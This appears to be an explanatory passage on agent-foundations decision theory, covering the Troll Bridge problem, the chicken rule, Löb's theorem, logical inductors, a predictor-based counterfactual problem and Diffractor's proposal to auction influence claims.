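In one version, the agent chooses the action with the higher expected utility unless it has given some action a probability of zero, in which case it takes that action. This "chicken rule" prevents the agent from dismissing an action just because it has proved it won't take that action. The troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross. The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes, so the rule should apply only if that logic is inconsistent, which makes crossing look well worth the risk.

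The agent still refuses to cross, because of Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". If X were provable, the agent would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off the bridge, so only the chicken rule could make it cross. If it did cross, the troll would blow up the bridge, so X would be true. The agent can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. It therefore becomes certain that crossing would give −10, and it stays off the bridge. It would stay off even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it would be certain of the loss and would not weigh how likely it was.

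Garrabrant's exploring agent takes any action whose probability is below ε, much as the chicken rule does with a threshold of zero. If the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason, the argument still works, with exploration as another possible explanation for crossing. According to *Troll Bridge*, a logical-inductor agent that explores may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski omits the proof of this claim.

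Once the agent has stopped, exploration only confirms its belief. Suppose it explores in 1 percent of rounds and crosses in half of those. While it was also crossing deliberately, it averaged

0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10 = 9.85

per round, and now it averages −0.05. Every crossing now ends in an explosion, so bets on an explosion given a crossing are accurate. The market loses nothing while the agent loses 9.9 units per round.

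A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs may also avoid the bridge if it starts with low expectations and the troll punishes its first attempts. But a learner that starts out optimistic keeps crossing, whereas the agent that reasons logically stops crossing no matter how good its experience has been.

A commenter argued that the agent's fear of crossing is rational, because an agent that needs proof before it crosses would have to prove its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied by analogy that a chess player shouldn't judge a move by assuming that only a mad player would make it, because the move may look mad only because the player always avoids it.

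Others doubted that the argument applies to logical inductors, since an agent that is unsure about logic can cross without a proof that crossing is safe. The reply was that such an agent still accepts any proof it finds, including the proof that crossing is a disaster. One possible way out is a variant of the inductor that limits how many bets a trader can make. In this variant, a proof of X may not be enough to make the agent believe X. If so, the argument fails at its first step, and the agent crosses.

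Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sets a stricter standard, under which the agent should cross and still give probability 1 to everything proven. It mentions an easy solution: judge actions by a separate account of what they bring about, rather than by what is likely given that the agent takes them. But then the agent has to learn what its influence is from something other than called-off bets.

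### A fact that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns influence on a branch that didn't happen, as in counterfactual mugging. In each round there is a random bit b that the agent knows and a powerful predictor doesn't. Utility is

(amount taken + b × 100 × Q) / 1,000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent would take 5 if b were 0. The predictor uses a much stronger inductor but learns the bits much later. It knows exactly what the agent would do for each value of the bit, including when it would explore, so unpredictable exploration no longer causes trouble.

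The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. This yields 0.005 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, for an average of 0.0575. Always taking 10 yields an average of 0.01. Yet an agent that learns from its own rounds ends up taking 10 almost every time. When b is 0, there is no reward for the prediction, so taking 5 earns 0.005 less than taking 10. When b is 1, nothing the agent does changes what it would have done if b had been 0.

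Exploring at b = 0 confirms that 5 is worse there, and exploring at b = 1 doesn't affect the reward. The agent has good evidence about each situation, but none of it shows how one affects the other. Its bets are again accurate, so the market loses nothing.

Garrabrant thinks this kind of problem is common. Poker players face it with every hand. People who want to be able to keep secrets face it too, and may refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. This does them a little social harm on most occasions and helps them on others.

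He also considers it a problem of stability. Before the agent learns b, it would want to commit to taking 5 whenever b is 0, and so would want to replace its own decision procedure. Löb's theorem caused trouble for early work on whether agents keep their properties over time, because its agents had to prove their actions acceptable. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility, and build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

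An ordinary updateless agent would solve the problem by returning to its prior over b. Garrabrant objected that a logical inductor has no such prior. Diffractor's query-answering inductor supplies a partial substitute, because the agent can ask what an earlier market would have estimated before it knew the bit. But this works only if the earlier market has a sound estimate of how strongly the reward depends on the agent's choice.

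### Many decisions and one past event

Such estimates are least reliable for the beliefs that lead to lock-in, which concern an event that happens only once. For every history, an early market might assign a good first observation a probability of 0.50 if the agent plays 0 at that history and 0.49 if it plays 1 there, although the agent's policy has no effect on the first observation. If the agent plays 0 everywhere because of this belief, every bet that depends on its playing 1 is called off, so the market never loses money on the belief.

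Disobedience would not do much to correct the market's prices either. Suppose the agent plays 1 at 1,000 histories, and for each of them a trader has bet on a good first observation at a price of 0.49. The trader gains 510 dollars if the first observation is good and loses 490 if it is bad, so its expected gain is 10 dollars. But all the bets depend on the same observation, so they amount to one large bet on a coin toss that is never repeated. If the bets were on 1,000 separate tosses, luck would typically move the result by about 16 dollars, and over many more tosses the expected gain would become larger than the typical effect of luck.

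A trader who can afford to lose one dollar could make only two of these bets, for an expected profit of 2 cents. In the earlier lock-in example, the same one-point error determined the agent's decision at every history after the first few observations. The agent may therefore lose almost all the utility available to it because of an error that would earn a trader an expected profit of only 2 cents.

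The bound of 1 on total influence applies to the weights in a strong locally affine environment. It doesn't constrain these prices, because conditional probabilities don't have to behave like such weights. For example, a market might assign probability 1 to the agent playing either 0 at all 1,023 histories of the ten-observation tree or 1 at all of them, with the first observation being good in the first case but not the second. The probability of a good first observation is then 1 given that the agent plays 0 at any one history, and 0 given that it plays 1 there. An agent that treats each difference as an influence gets a total of 1,023. The probabilities are consistent, so no trader can make a riskless profit from them.

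### Making traders pay for claims of influence

To fix this, Diffractor proposes determining influence measures by auction. A trader who claims that something has a high expected value must put down a large amount of money, and learns only later whether it has won. A trader who claims on a single day that the agent's action is important in every situation goes broke, because refunds don't arrive until the next day.

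In a simple version, a trader might have to deposit x dollars to claim an influence of x. If all the traders together had $1, the influences they claimed on any day could add up to at most 1. Claiming an influence of 0.01 at each of 1,023 histories would require $10.23, whereas in the ordinary market a trader could support all 1,023 claims with a fraction of a cent if nobody bet against it.

Diffractor calls the details quite tricky and has not worked them out, but doesn't think the task is impossible. Because traders get refunds, they could claim the same total again the next day. This may not matter, since an agent that defers to its day-10 self needs a limit only on the influences claimed on day 10. Deciding when a trader should lose its deposit is harder. In a repeated game, later rounds can show whether a claim about the next round was right. But no later result can directly test a claim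 about how the agent's policy affected the first observation, and a rich trader might keep its whole deposit on a false claim indefinitely.
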